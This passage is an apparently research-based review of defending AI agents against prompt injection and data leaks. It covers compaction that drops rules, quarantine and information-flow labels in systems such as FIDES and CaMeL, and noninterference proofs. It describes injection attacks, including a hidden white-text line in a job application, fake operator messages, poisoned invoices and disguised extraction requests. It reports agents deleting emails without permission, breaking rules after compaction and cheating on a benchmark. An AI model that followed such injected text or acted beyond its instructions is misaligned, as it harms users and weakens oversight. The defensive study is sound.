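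Provenance records list what the model read but leave out what people read. Suppose the hiring manager sees the remark about time off and replies that the job involves a lot of travel. The system stores the reply as a new source with no link to the medical note, so the reply remains after the note is deleted. If the applicant mentions the illness again in another message, that message remains too.

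### Rules lost in compaction

A summary that leaves out a secret may also leave out a rule the model is supposed to follow. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models a workplace rule, some routine work, and then a request that would break the rule if carried out. In one task, the rule forbade emailing anyone outside the company, and the user later asked the model to email an outside lawyer. Across nine tasks, the models broke the rule at these rates:

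| What the agent had in its context | Rule broken |
|---|---|
| The rule, in the full conversation | 0% |
| A summary of the conversation | 30% |
| No rule at any point | 47% |
| A summary, with the rule pinned next to it | 0% |

In compacted runs, including some in which an attacker tried to get the rule deleted, agents never broke a rule that the summary had kept, but they broke 38% of those it had dropped. When Chen edited summaries by hand, GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60% of runs where the summary omitted it and in none where Chen had put it back. Across five workplace rules, GLM-5.1 broke the rule 7% of the time when it used its own summaries and 53% of the time when it used summaries by DeepSeek-V4. Choosing a model that follows rules well for the agent is therefore not enough if another model writes the summaries.

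Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for company rules, such as a $100 spending limit, but by only 6 points for norms that models often follow without being told, such as not disclosing someone's social security number. Most of a hiring company's rules are of the first kind. Shorter summaries also led to more violations, which rose from 7% to 28% when Chen cut the limit from 300 words to 15. Repeated compaction increased violations too, to 78% after four rounds.

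DeepSeek-V4 broke the rule more often after compaction (59%) than when it had never received the rule (37%). Chen suggests that a summary can make the forbidden task look normal, but each figure comes from 27 runs, so the difference could be due to chance.

A similar loss can lead an agent to act without permission. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails to delete, and told it not to act until the user said so. It deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, when the user told it only to continue, it deleted emails in 30 of 100 sessions. The summary had omitted the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 sessions (8%) where the summary kept it. These rates are close to Chen's.

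Summaries lose such instructions at widely varying rates. Wang and colleagues added instructions to conversations of about 100,000 tokens and found that compaction kept only 17% of them on average. Two methods that don't use a language model to write a summary kept almost none, while GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% in its best setting and 6.7% in its worst. Salle and colleagues found a much higher average, 81%, in 44 real coding sessions. More than a third of the instructions in those sessions described features of the software, and summaries usually keep instructions of that kind.

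Summaries dropped 6.2% of those feature requirements, but 35.9% of the instructions on how to work and 36.8% of those on what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary focuses on what it needs to continue. An agent can also recover many requirements by rereading the code it has written, whereas an instruction not to touch a folder may exist only in the conversation.

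This loss may not show up in test scores. In one benchmark, agents rebuild a program from scratch under three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary left out about one of the three rules and the tenth left out about two, even though the summary prompt included an instruction to keep constraints. Yet for the two models with the longest context windows, compacting more often made little difference to the scores. Cheating began before the first compaction in these runs, so the lost rules can't explain why it started.

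### Pinning the rules

Chen's remedy, pinning, stores the rules outside the conversation and adds them back word for word after every compaction. It used about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero. It didn't make the agents overcautious, since they completed 99% of permitted tasks with the rule pinned and 90% with the rule in the original conversation. Putting the rule in the system message also works if the program doesn't compact that message.

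Pinning a rule fails more often when later text claims to cancel it. A fake operator message in the recent conversation raised violations from 0% to 17%. Labelling the pinned rule as one that the conversation couldn't override lowered the rate only to 10%, because the model still had to judge from text alone who had the authority to change the rule.

The system also has to identify which sentences are rules. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and copy any lasting instructions into a list, which was added after the summary. The list kept 90 to 95% of the instructions. In a test with two possible answers, the share of answers that followed the instruction rose from about 54% to between 93 and 96%.

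Restoring a rule may not undo the other changes a summary made. In the email experiment, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions when the user repeated the instruction to wait. Wang and colleagues describe one session in which the summary gave the task as deleting promotional emails and spam, although the user had asked only for suggestions. An agent that reads this summary has a reason to delete emails even if the instruction to wait appears beside it.

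Pinning can also preserve information that someone wants deleted. If the manager writes "don't hold her epilepsy against her" and that rule is pinned, the diagnosis will survive every later compaction. It would be safer to pin a rule that covers all applicants and doesn't mention the illness, such as "don't consider health", and to apply deletion requests to the pinned list too.

### What an agent does after losing its history

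Deleting old text can also make an agent worse at its work. In *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting*, Vallecillos-Ruiz, Bouzenia and colleagues (2026) ran two coding agents 9,400 times on 100 software problems, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They varied what they deleted, how much, and when. Delayed deletion left each step in place for two more turns. Immediate deletion removed it before the model's next turn, so the agent never read the deleted tool results. The table shows how many problems the agents solved when the researchers deleted all the material.

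| Deleted | Mini-SWE-agent, delayed | Mini-SWE-agent, immediate | Trae agent, delayed | Trae agent, immediate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.6 | 72.6 | 74.6 | 74.6 |
| Reasoning | 74 | 75 | 72 | 77 |
| Tool results | 69 | 14 | 70 | 0 |
| Whole steps | 59 | 2 | 43 | 0 |

The agents could therefore lose all their old reasoning without solving noticeably fewer problems. This is encouraging for a company that wants to discard reasoning influenced by a medical note. But agents that lost their old reasoning wrote more new reasoning, up to twice as much per turn with the delay and five times as much without it. Deleting reasoning may also seem safer than deleting tool results partly because reasoning takes up less space, so less text is removed.

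With delayed deletion of all tool results, Trae agent solved almost as many problems as without deletion, but its median run grew by 73%. With immediate deletion of whole steps, in every run it listed the same directory repeatedly until it ran out of turns. Deleting random words from a result was often worse than deleting the whole result and leaving a notice. The agent sometimes mistook the remaining fragments for damaged files and tried to repair them.

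Deletion also often fails to save money. When every input token was priced the same, delayed deletion lowered the estimated cost in 26 of 42 comparisons. But model providers usually charge much less for text they can reuse from the KV cache, and deleting an old step prevents that reuse for everything after it. With this pricing, delayed deletion didn't lower the estimated cost in any of the 42 comparisons.

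Much of the extra work came from reading the same files again. When the researchers deleted whole steps, Trae agent's share of repeated reads rose to as much as 7.5 times its normal level with the delay and 10.6 times without it. The agents returned to deleted results 1.5 to 5 times as often as to those that remained. Clearing the medical note from the hiring assistant's context may therefore have only a brief effect if the assistant can still open the application and read the note again.

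## Keeping material out of the deciding model's context

Quarantine keeps protected material out of the context of the planner, the part of an agent that decides which tools to call, so nothing has to be removed later. The planner can still use the material by referring to it by name. If the material has to be read, a quarantined model reads it, and ordinary software controls where that model's answers can go.

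### Labels for secrecy and trust

Quarantine relies on labels from information-flow control. Costa and colleagues give each piece of data two labels. The secrecy label is the set of people who may read the data. The trust label is "untrusted" if an outsider could have written the data and "trusted" otherwise.

Anything computed from two pieces of data takes the stricter label of each kind. Let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be the sets of permitted readers, and let $t_1$ and $t_2$ be 0 for trusted data and 1 for untrusted data. The combined label is

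$$(R_1, t_1) \sqcup (R_2, t_2) = \bigl(R_1 \cap R_2,\; \max(t_1, t_2)\bigr).$$

Suppose the hiring manager and the office that arranges adjustments are both allowed to read an applicant's work history, but only the office is allowed to read the medical note. Only the office may then read a summary based on both documents. The summary is also untrusted, because the applicant wrote the source material.

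Labels that combine like this form a lattice, an ordering by strictness in which any two labels have a least strict label that is at least as strict as both. Dorothy Denning introduced lattices to computer security in 1976.

A model's output takes the combined label of everything in its context. One email from a stranger makes the whole context untrusted, even if the email is harmless and the fifty other messages are trusted.

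Costa and colleagues then apply two rules before each tool call. An agent may take a consequential action, such as making a payment, only if it chose the action in a trusted context. It may send data only to people who are allowed to read it. After the lunch email, the agent can't pay an invoice for the rest of the session. This is safe but blocks a lot of legitimate work, so quarantine is meant to keep the planner's own context trusted for as long as possible.

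### The dual-model pattern and CaMeL

In 2023, the programmer Simon Willison proposed splitting an agent into two models. The privileged model reads the user's request and calls tools. Untrusted text goes only to the quarantined model, which can't call tools. The quarantined model's results go into named variables, so the privileged model can send "summary 1" to the manager without having the summary's text in its context.

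The CaMeL system (Debenedetti et al., 2025) also fixes the plan in advance. Its privileged model turns the user's request into a program before reading any data (Girrens and Wang, 2026, *SPA*). While the program runs, the system records where each value came from and who may receive it, and checks every tool call against that tool's policy.

For the hiring company, the program might open an application, ask the quarantined model for the years of relevant experience, and enter the number in the manager's spreadsheet. The hidden line in the application could make the quarantined model report a false number. It couldn't add a step that emails the other candidates' files to someone, because the planner wrote the steps without reading the application. But the planner also can't add a useful step if the application contains something unexpected, such as a link to a portfolio.

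### A job application in FIDES

FIDES, the planner that Costa and colleagues built, chooses one step at a time. When a tool returns a result, the software compares its label with that of the planner's context. If adding the result would make the context's label stricter, the software stores the result in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. Otherwise, the planner sees the result itself.

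The planner can send the quarantined model a question about a variable and specify the format of the answer, such as yes or no, or one of a list of options. The software allows the model to generate only tokens that fit that format. The answer is stored in a new variable, which the planner can open with a tool called "inspect".

Opening a variable adds its label to the planner's context. FIDES includes the answer's format in the label and ranks formats by how much information they can carry, from yes-or-no answers up to free text. A company can then let the planner act on an untrusted yes or no but not on untrusted free text.

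Suppose the manager asks the assistant to book an interview if the applicant has three years in a similar job, and to send her a summary of the work history. The application arrives in separate fields, and the hidden line is in the work history.

| Step | What the planner sees | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| Open the application | Variable names for the name, work history and medical note | Stores the contents out of sight |
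| Ask the quarantined model whether the work history shows three years in a similar job | The name of a new variable | Forces a yes or no |
| Inspect the answer | "Yes" | Adds an untrusted yes-or-no answer to the context's label |
| Book an interview for the person in the name variable | A confirmation | Allows it if the policy accepts untrusted yes-or-no answers |
| Ask the quarantined model to summarise the work history | The name of a new variable | Gives the summary the work history's label |
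| Send the summary to the manager | A confirmation | Allows it, because she may read the work history |

The planner never reads the name, the medical note or the hidden line. The quarantined model reads the work history, including the hidden line, but not the name or the medical note, so the name and the note can't affect its yes-or-no answer unless the work history also reveals them.

If the planner mistakenly included the medical note in the material to summarise, only the adjustments office would be allowed to read the summary, and a strict policy would stop it from reaching the manager. Costa and colleagues used a looser policy for most messages in their tests. It allowed a message to go to someone who wasn't a permitted reader if the planner had decided in a trusted context to send it, on the assumption that the user wanted this. The hiring company would have to remove that exception,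 because otherwise the planner could reveal the diagnosis by mistake, even without an attacker.

### Tasks that depend on the data

Some tasks are impossible if the planner learns nothing about the data. Let $A(d)$ be the set of action sequences that complete a task when the stored data are $d$. Costa and colleagues call the task data-independent if

$$\bigcap_d A(d) \neq \varnothing,$$

which means that at least one sequence works whatever the data turn out to be. Otherwise, the task is data-dependent.

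Sending the manager a summary of each application is data-independent, because the assistant opens each application, summarises it and sends the summary regardless of what the application contains. The summaries differ, but the planner can pass them along in variables. Booking interviews only for qualified applicants is data-dependent. A planner given only variable names receives the same text for a strong application as for a weak one, so it has no basis for choosing between them.

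In the example above, a single yes or no is enough. But if the manager asks the assistant to carry out the tasks listed in an email, the planner needs the instructions themselves, which are the kind of untrusted text that quarantine keeps out.

The company could sometimes redesign its tools instead. A booking tool could take the variable containing the yes or no and either book an interview or file the application. The planner would then take the same steps for every applicant, without the answer entering its context. However, a model with the hidden line in its context would still produce that answer.

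Costa and colleagues classified the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents against prompt injection in four simulated settings. About 95% of the office tasks and 90% of the travel tasks were data-independent. Roughly half of the office tasks and all of the data-independent travel tasks needed a quarantined model to process text. In both the banking and Slack settings, more than 40% of tasks were data-dependent.

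### FIDES on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues compared FIDES, which hides text in variables, with a basic planner that reads every tool result directly. In their attack, the injected text named the exact tools the agent should call. With the label checks off, the basic planner carried out 152 injections and FIDES carried out 21, because its planner sometimes opened a variable and followed the instructions inside. With the checks on, neither carried out any, so the basic planner was just as secure, but hiding text in variables let FIDES complete more tasks.

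The table shows the average share of tasks completed across the four settings when there was no attack.

| Planner | GPT-4o, checks off | GPT-4o, checks on | o1, checks off | o1, checks on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 84.3% | 41.9% | 84.0% | 44.4% |
| FIDES | 60.6% | 50.0% | 77.6% | 60.8% |

With the checks on, FIDES's task completion rate was about 8 percentage points higher than the basic planner's with GPT-4o, and 16 points higher with the reasoning model o1. With the checks off, the extra machinery lowered task completion by 6.3 points with o1 but by 23.7 with GPT-4o, which often mixed up variable names or didn't use the quarantined model when it should have.

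A company that now runs an unprotected agent would instead want to compare the basic planner without checks to FIDES with them. That change lowers task completion by about 23 points with o1 and 34 with GPT-4o. Many of the lost tasks are ones the policy is supposed to block, such as reading a file and making the payments it describes.

The finding that no injection succeeded also depends on how Costa and colleagues labelled the data and counted attacks. They labelled a field as untrusted if any of AgentDojo's attacks used it, so no attack could arrive through a field wrongly labelled as trusted. They also didn't count attacks that only changed the wording of an answer, such as one that made the agent recommend a particular place to visit. The hidden line asking for an interview recommendation is this kind of attack. The version they tested didn't enforce fixed answer formats, so the results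 don't show how safe it is to act on an untrusted yes or no.

Newer models make the AgentDojo benchmark less informative. In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) ran four models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, on the benchmark's Slack tasks. All four resisted all 105 standard attacks even without a policy. The researchers therefore simulated a worst case where a model always tries to carry out any injected instruction it reads. Up to 42% of attacks then succeeded without policies, and none succeeded with them.

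Their system, ELBA, has the agent write its actions as a program in Haskell, a language whose type checker can reject many forbidden actions before the program runs. Other checks happen while it runs. For example, a model can keep its tools after reading untrusted text, but the software then restricts what it can do with them. With policies on, ELBA completed about twice as many of the Slack tasks as CaMeL. But under the worst-case attack, Opus 4.7 completed fewer tasks with the policies (351 of 735) than without them (523).

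### Approvals instead of refusals

Counting every blocked action as a failure is a little unfair to these systems, because many real agents already ask a person before doing anything important. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) therefore count the approvals an agent needs. The basic agent asks about every consequential action, while a system with labels asks only when an action would break a rule.

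On AgentDojo with the model o3-mini, the basic agent needed an average of 48.2 approvals over its completed tasks. Adding labels reduced this to 32.4 without lowering the completion rate, and FIDES needed 18.8.

In FIDES, the planner isn't given the rules and may open a variable unnecessarily, which makes its context untrusted and blocks later steps. Kolluri and colleagues' agent, Prudentia, gives the planner information about the labels and rules. Before opening a variable, the planner must give a reason and list the tool calls it expects to make next. With o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of tasks without any approvals, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for the basic agent. With o4-mini, it needed about half as many approvals as FIDES (19.2 against 36.8) but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%).

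Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data, after which the system treats it as trusted. If a harmless email lists ten jobs to do, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. This saves time, but one mistaken endorsement can affect all ten actions. A manager asked to endorse the job application would see a normal page, because the hidden line is in white letters. The approval screen would have to show her the text the model reads rather than the page the applicant designed. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of such screens to later work.

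On WASP, a benchmark in which agents browse simulated websites, Prudentia blocked every attack without needing any approvals. Attacks diverted the basic agent from its task in 15 to 61% of cases, depending on the model and site. Prudentia also usually completed more tasks, because injected instructions could not disrupt its planner. But every user task was to post a comment or upvote a post, and the planner can do both without access to what anyone wrote.

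### Labels on commands and files

Many agents work through a shell, a program that runs typed commands. Shell commands are hard to label in advance, because a short command can start a script that opens hundreds of files. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that instead records which files each command opens and which servers it contacts, and combines their labels. The system holds file changes in a separate layer until it has checked them against the policy. It checks network requests before they leave, because they can't be undone once sent.

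The system stores each file's label with the file, so the label persists across sessions. If the hiring assistant's notes on a medical record remain after a rewind, an assistant that later opens them becomes subject to their restrictions again.

Kim and colleagues tested the system with GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office-style tasks and 89 command-line tasks. They compared it with a permissive setup that required approval for every action it couldn't guarantee was safe. Approvals per completed task fell from 6.7 to 1.2 for the office tasks and from 9.7 to 0.4 for the command-line tasks. Completion rates fell too, from 96.1% to 88.2% and from 77.5% to 67.8%.

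Users may also answer permission requests more carefully when there are fewer of them. Kim and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic that users approve about 93% of Claude Code's permission requests and pay less attention as they receive more. In 39 of 45 runs in which an attack reached the model, the new system's first request was about the attack. But the approver in these tests was software that always made the right choice, so the tests don't show whether people would notice the attack.

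When nobody was available to approve anything, the system still blocked all 40 attacks that reached a model. It completed every office task whose inputs were all public or all trusted, but only 6 of 27 runs that combined confidential and untrusted material. A job application is both confidential and untrusted, so the hiring company will probably need a person to give approval.

### Agents that remember earlier requests

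Old results must stay quarantined when an agent reuses them. In an example from Girrens and Wang, an agent reads an invoice that contains an attacker's account number, and the next day the user asks the agent to pay the invoice they discussed. Even if the planner takes the right steps, the money goes to the attacker.

The SPA system writes a complete plan for each request before running any tools, and stores the results with their labels. When a later request arrives, the planner receives a description of each stored result, such as "details of the Acme invoice", but not its contents. The software fetches the contents only when the plan runs, and applies the original label. It rejects the whole plan before running it if any step would give untrusted data to a tool that requires trusted data.

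With GPT-5.4 nano, turning on the label checks reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo from 0.4% to 0.0%, but task completion fell from 53.0% to 29.0%. On a version that spreads each task over several requests, successful attacks fell from 0.3% to 0.2% and completion from 62.5% to 35.3%. Writing the plan first had already stopped almost every attack, so on these figures the labels seem to add too little protection to justify the drop in completion. But writing the plan first doesn't protect the account number, and Girrens and Wang acknowledge that their attack barely tests threats stored in memory.

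The large drop in completed tasks comes mainly from plans that pass outside data to important actions, which users often want. To invite an applicant to an interview, the hiring assistant has to use the email address in the application. The address is untrusted because the applicant supplied it, but it is also the correct one. A usable policy would have to accept an applicant's address for that applicant's own letter and nothing else.

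### Leaks through ordinary requests

An attacker can get private information from an agent without injecting any instructions. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to disguise a request for it. The attacker can ask the agent to fill in its part of a shared document, or can send the request through one channel and collect the answer through another. The attacker can also list true and false records about someone and ask the agent to delete the false ones, which leaves the true records in place without the agent writing anything private.

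If someone sent the hiring assistant a list of possible reasons for an applicant's ten-month gap and asked it to remove the errors, the assistant could reveal the applicant's epilepsy by leaving it on the list. The three attacks extracted 44 to 76% of the private items from a model instructed to check identity and consent. This defence failed mostly because the model didn't recognise the task as a request for information.

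Shim and colleagues' system, FlowSeal, lets an agent read private records but intercepts everything the agent tries to write or share. It labels records by owner, using information such as an email's sender or a document's access list. If the agent tries to write to someone the owner hasn't approved, a separate model receives the protected records and the proposed text, and returns only "safe" or "blocked". Across eight attacks, FlowSeal reduced leakage to between 0 and 3.3% of private items. The agent completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best alternative.

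An attacker can't persuade the agent to skip the check, because software runs it every time. But a model still decides whether to release text, and it can make mistakes. FlowSeal is therefore more flexible but less certain than a strict rule about permitted readers.

### Missing labels and broad labels

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced the release of FIDES in May 2026 as an experimental part of the company's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. In the post's example, an agent reads a bug report that contains a hidden instruction to open a file of passwords and post its contents publicly. The agent may follow the instruction and open the file, but because the file's contents are private, FIDES then blocks it from posting a public comment. By default, FIDES also hides untrusted text from the main model.

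The developer has to supply the labels, and the software treats data from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public. If the hiring company adds a tool that opens attached portfolios and forgets to label it, the assistant will trust a stranger's PDF as much as an instruction from the manager. Microsoft is considering the opposite default, which would be safer but would block more work until someone labelled every tool.

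A label can also be wrong. The company might mark its personnel database as trusted because only staff can edit it, even though staff regularly paste applicants' text into it. Costa and colleagues infer an email's permitted readers from its sender and recipients, but someone may have since shared it more widely.

Broad labels cause unnecessary blocks. Kim and colleagues' system gives everything from one website the same label. It also gives everything a command writes the same label, even if a confidential file the command opened had no effect on the result. FIDES can label each field of a form separately, which is how the example above kept the name away from the quarantined model. If the application came as a single PDF, the name, medical note and work history would share one variable, and the quarantined model would read all three. The company would then have to redact the file first or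 ask a model to ignore what it has read.

Costa and colleagues mention a more precise approach from Siddiqui and colleagues (2024). It estimates which messages influenced a response, then generates the response again from those messages alone, so the new response needs only their labels. The lunch email would no longer block an unrelated payment, but the method requires extra model calls.

### Wrong answers that break no rule

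Labels control where data can go, but they don't make an answer correct. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email containing instructions for the quarantined model to write an empty summary. The planner sends it to the right person, and every check passes.

Planners that can't see the data also sometimes guess. In one AgentDojo task, the user asked about the price of a New Year's gift, but the transaction descriptions were hidden in variables. The planner noticed that only one transaction took place on January 1 and reported its amount, which was the right answer. In another task, the planner had to change the user's password if any transaction looked suspicious. It changed the password because one amount was large, without reading what the payment was for. A hiring assistant might similarly judge an application by its length or arrival time if those were the only details it could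 see.

The hidden line is harder to deal with, because it can cause the quarantined model to answer yes when asked whether the applicant has three years' experience. Restricting the answer to yes or no is a strong protection against an attacker who wants to take over the agent, but a weak one against an applicant who only needs a yes.

The company could ask for less judgement from the quarantined model that reads the application. The model could return job titles from a fixed list, with start and end dates, and ordinary software could add up the years. Dates are easier to check than an unexplained yes, and the software could compare them with those the references give. The hidden line could still make the model report dates that aren't in the application, so someone would need to check a sample against the original.

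## Proving that withheld material has no effect

An agent that resists every attack in a benchmark may still fail against the next one. The hiring company could test its assistant on a thousand applications, with and without a medical note, and find no difference in the answers, yet the note could still change the answer on the next application. A proof can cover every application, including ones that an attacker has yet to write, but only if the company can state exactly what it wants to prove.

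The usual property is noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined in 1982. Let $x$ be the part of the input that an observer may see, $h$ the protected part, and $f(x,h)$ the output that the observer sees. A program has noninterference if

$$f(x,h) = f(x,h') \quad \text{for every } x, h \text{ and } h'.$$

If the observer is the hiring manager, $h$ is the medical note, $x$ is the rest of the application, and $f(x,h)$ is the decision and summary that reach her. The same equation describes integrity if $h$ is the hidden line and $f(x,h)$ is the set of actions that only trusted text should determine.

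Noninterference means that two runs differing only in the withheld material give the same answer, so nobody can confirm it by reading the log of one run. If an assistant reads a note about an applicant's epilepsy and rejects the applicant without mentioning it, the log looks harmless even if the assistant would have accepted the same applicant had it not seen the note.

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so the definition has to compare probabilities. Let $C$ and $C'$ be two contexts that look alike to an observer $m$, meaning that they differ only in material $m$ can't see. Let $P_m(y \mid C)$ be the probability that $m$ sees output $y$. Noninterference then requires

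$$P_m(y \mid C) = P_m(y \mid C') \quad \text{for every } y.$$

The condition fails if the chance of an interview is 70% with one note and 60% with another, even though both answers are possible with either note. To meet it, replacing the note must have no influence in any application. Testing cannot prove this, because it only estimates the influence in the applications tested.

### Runs that don't finish

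Most practical guarantees don't cover whether a run finishes. A secret can make a program crash or loop forever, and no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will finish. A system that enforces labels also stops runs that would break a rule, and a secret can determine which runs it stops.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, work out what this exception should mean for random models. Let $\mu(y)$ and $\nu(y)$ be the probabilities of visible output $y$ for two contexts that look alike. If some runs never finish, these probabilities add up to less than one. Garby and colleagues call $\mu$ and $\nu$ compatible if there is some $\omega$, with a total of at most one, such that

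$$\mu(y) \le \omega(y) \quad \text{and} \quad \nu(y) \le \omega(y) \quad \text{for every } y.$$

In other words, the two distributions could become equal if more of the runs finished.

Suppose the assistant answers yes or no with probability 0.5 each when there is no medical note. With the note, it answers yes with probability 0.5 and no with probability 0.25, and the system stops the run with probability 0.25. These two distributions are compatible because replacing the stopped runs with no answers would make them equal. If the note instead raised the probability of yes to 0.6 and lowered that of no to 0.4, they would not be compatible, because $\omega$ would have to assign at least 0.6 to yes and at least 0.5 to no, for a total of at least 1.1.

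Garby and colleagues tried a definition that compares only the finished runs, which might seem simpler, but rejected it. In the example, "yes" makes up half of the finished runs without the note and two thirds with it, so this definition would fail a program in which the note changes only which runs finish.

Compatibility also limits how much can leak. If $d_\mu$ and $d_\nu$ are the probabilities that the two runs don't finish, then

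$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_y |\mu(y) - \nu(y)| \;\le\; \frac{d_\mu + d_\nu}{2}.$$

The left side is the distance used earlier to measure influence, applied to the outputs of finished runs. In the example, both sides equal 0.125. If both runs always finish, the distance is zero, so the distributions are identical. The guarantee is much weaker if 40% of runs get stuck.

An observer who can tell that a run has stopped learns more. Counting "no answer" as another output raises the distance in the example to 0.25. In general, the limit becomes the larger of $d_\mu$ and $d_\nu$ instead of their average. A company that relies on this kind of proof should therefore keep stopped runs rare and hide them from anyone who shouldn't know the secret.

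### Send, receive, fork and clear

Garby and colleagues prove their result for LLMbda, a small programming language for writing agents. It adds operations on a conversation with a model to the lambda calculus, a minimal language in which programs are built from functions. Every value has a label, which in the simplest version can mark it as untrusted, secret, both or neither. The conversation also has a label, which is at least as strict as the label of anything in it.

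| Operation | Effect on the conversation | Effect on its label |
|---|---|---|
| Send | Adds a message | Becomes strict enough to cover the message |
| Receive | Adds the model's reply, which the program can run as code | Stays the same, and the reply's results carry it |
| Fork | Runs part of the program on a copy, then restores the original | Returns to what it was, while the result keeps its own label |
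| Clear | Deletes all messages | Resets to the label of the current point in the program |

LLMbda labels the current point in a program because reaching that point can reveal information. If the program runs a step only when the applicant has epilepsy, anyone who knows the step ran knows the diagnosis. LLMbda therefore treats everything computed in that step as secret.

Fork is similar to rewinding a conversation, but it also tracks what the program brings back from the fork. If the hiring company assessed each application in its own fork, each result would still carry that application's labels.

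A program can also isolate a model by forking the conversation, clearing the copy, sending it a prompt and returning the reply. The model then reads only that prompt, as a quarantined model would. CaMeL and FIDES build this separation into their design, but in LLMbda it is a short function that a program can use wherever it needs it. The company could use it to read portfolios in isolation and still include references from a trusted source in the main conversation, without building a new system.

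The proofs for FIDES cover a particular kind of planning loop. CaMeL runs whatever program its planner writes, but has no comparable theorem. Garby and colleagues prove noninterference, except for unfinished runs, for every LLMbda program that makes no exceptions to its labels, including programs that ask a model to write code and then run it.

The proof uses an imaginary interpreter that skips any step whose label the observer can't see and substitutes an empty value, so it gives the same distribution for any two inputs that look alike to the observer. It also produces each visible output at least as often as the real interpreter does, since a skipped step can't get stuck. Its distribution is therefore the $\omega$ that makes the two real distributions compatible.

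The proof is checked in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and the interpreter is written in Lean too, so the theorem applies to the program that runs the agent. In many other systems, the proof covers only a simplified model of the code, so a mistake in the code can break the guarantee.

### When a secret decides whether to send a message

In one example, a program sends the model a public message saying that $x$ is false. If a secret is true, the program then sends a message setting $x$ to true. Finally, it asks the model for the value of $x$.

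When the secret is true, LLMbda stops the run before the program sends the conditional message. Whether the program reaches this step depends on the secret, and LLMbda doesn't let such a step change a conversation that is public, as this one is.

Marking the conversation as secret when the message is sent isn't enough to protect the secret. If the secret is true, the program sends the message, and the answer "true" is hidden from an outside observer. But if the secret is false, the program never sends the message, so the conversation stays public and the observer sees "false". The observer can then infer the secret from a public answer, even though the label on each message was correct.

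Stopping the run still reveals something, because an observer who notices the missing answer can infer that the secret was true. But the program can't reveal another secret this way, because the run is over. The leak is at most one bit, and it comes only from whether the run finished, which the theorem allows.

The programmer can avoid the problem by always sending a message and letting the secret determine only its text, such as "set $x$ to true" or "leave $x$ alone". The message is then secret in both cases, so the conversation and final answer become secret too. The hiring assistant could handle medical notes the same way, by adding a message about health for every applicant and keeping that conversation from the manager.

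### Two leaks in CaMeL

Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL can miss the influence of a step that didn't run. CaMeL tracks labels through the variables in a program, but when a secret determines whether a variable changes, CaMeL updates that variable's label only if the change happens.

Suppose a program has two public variables, A and B, both set to yes. If a secret account balance is high, the program changes A to no. Then, if A is still yes, it changes B to no. When the balance is high, A becomes no and is marked secret, and the program skips the change to B, which stays yes and public. When the balance is low, A stays yes, so B becomes no and is still public. B therefore reveals whether the balance is high, but CaMeL lets the program act on it because it is marked public in both cases.

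Researchers have known since the 1970s that a system that labels only what happens can miss information revealed by what didn't happen. LLMbda avoids this leak because its values don't change after the program creates them, and the rule described above applies to the conversation, which does change.

The other leak comes from the code around CaMeL. When a program fails, a loop outside the label-tracking system prompts the model to try again. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit, which the loop carries into the next attempt without a label. Repeated attempts can reveal the whole secret, as repeated yes-or-no questions revealed the salary earlier.

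To limit this, CaMeL censors the error messages that the loop passes on, but there is no formal guarantee that this is enough. Zhou and colleagues, who built the ELBA system, also conclude that retry logic has to run inside the same checked language as the agent's own code.

Moving the loop inside creates a different problem. If an attempt reads an untrusted file and fails, the error message is untrusted, and so is any plan the model writes after reading it. Garby and colleagues avoid this with an agent called Randori, which tests its code on made-up data before it touches the real data. During these tests, payments do nothing and every file contains the same placeholder text. The model can therefore correct its code without reading anything untrusted, and then write the plan that will run on the real account.

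The theorem covers a single run of the interpreter, so a script outside LLMbda could still restart the whole program and collect one bit each time. The company would have to limit restarts separately.

### Declassification and endorsement

Many useful tasks break strict noninterference. The adjustments office may need to tell the manager to book a ground-floor room, which reveals something about an applicant's health. An agent that invites an applicant to an interview has to use an email address the applicant supplied. Information-flow systems therefore allow deliberate exceptions. Declassification releases chosen secret data, and endorsement treats chosen untrusted data as trusted for a particular purpose.

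In LLMbda, endorsement is an explicit instruction, so a reviewer can search a program for every place that uses it. In one example, an isolated model reads an untrusted email and sorts it into one of a few categories. The program endorses the category and uses it as the subject line of a reply. An attacker who wrote the email could change which category the model picks, but couldn't put their own text in the subject line.

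Endorsing a value changes only its trust label, so a password that is both untrusted and secret stays secret. Garby and colleagues prove that secrets stay protected however often a program endorses data and whatever an attacker writes. With the two kinds of label swapped, the same theorem would show that integrity stays protected when a program declassifies, or releases, secrets.

An attacker might try to get the agent to run code that endorses the attacker's data. This normally fails, because code from untrusted text runs at an untrusted point in the program, and anything it endorses stays untrusted. But if the program has already endorsed that text by mistake, the code runs as trusted and can endorse anything. Garby and colleagues suggest marking endorsed values permanently and refusing to endorse them again.

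FIDES's exception for values with few possibilities is more automatic, since a policy can accept any untrusted yes or no because it carries at most one bit. Garby and colleagues object that no one can tell from a particular run whether such a value was a harmless exception or a real leak. They also show how to add a similar limit to LLMbda's endorsement, using a fixed list of permitted values, but they haven't proved how much information can get through it.

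In this version, the program has to endorse a copy of the untrusted value before comparing that copy with the list, and release the copy only if it matches. If it doesn't match, the program continues with the original untrusted value. If the program instead checks the untrusted value before endorsing a copy, the result of the check is also untrusted, and any endorsement that depends on it has no effect.

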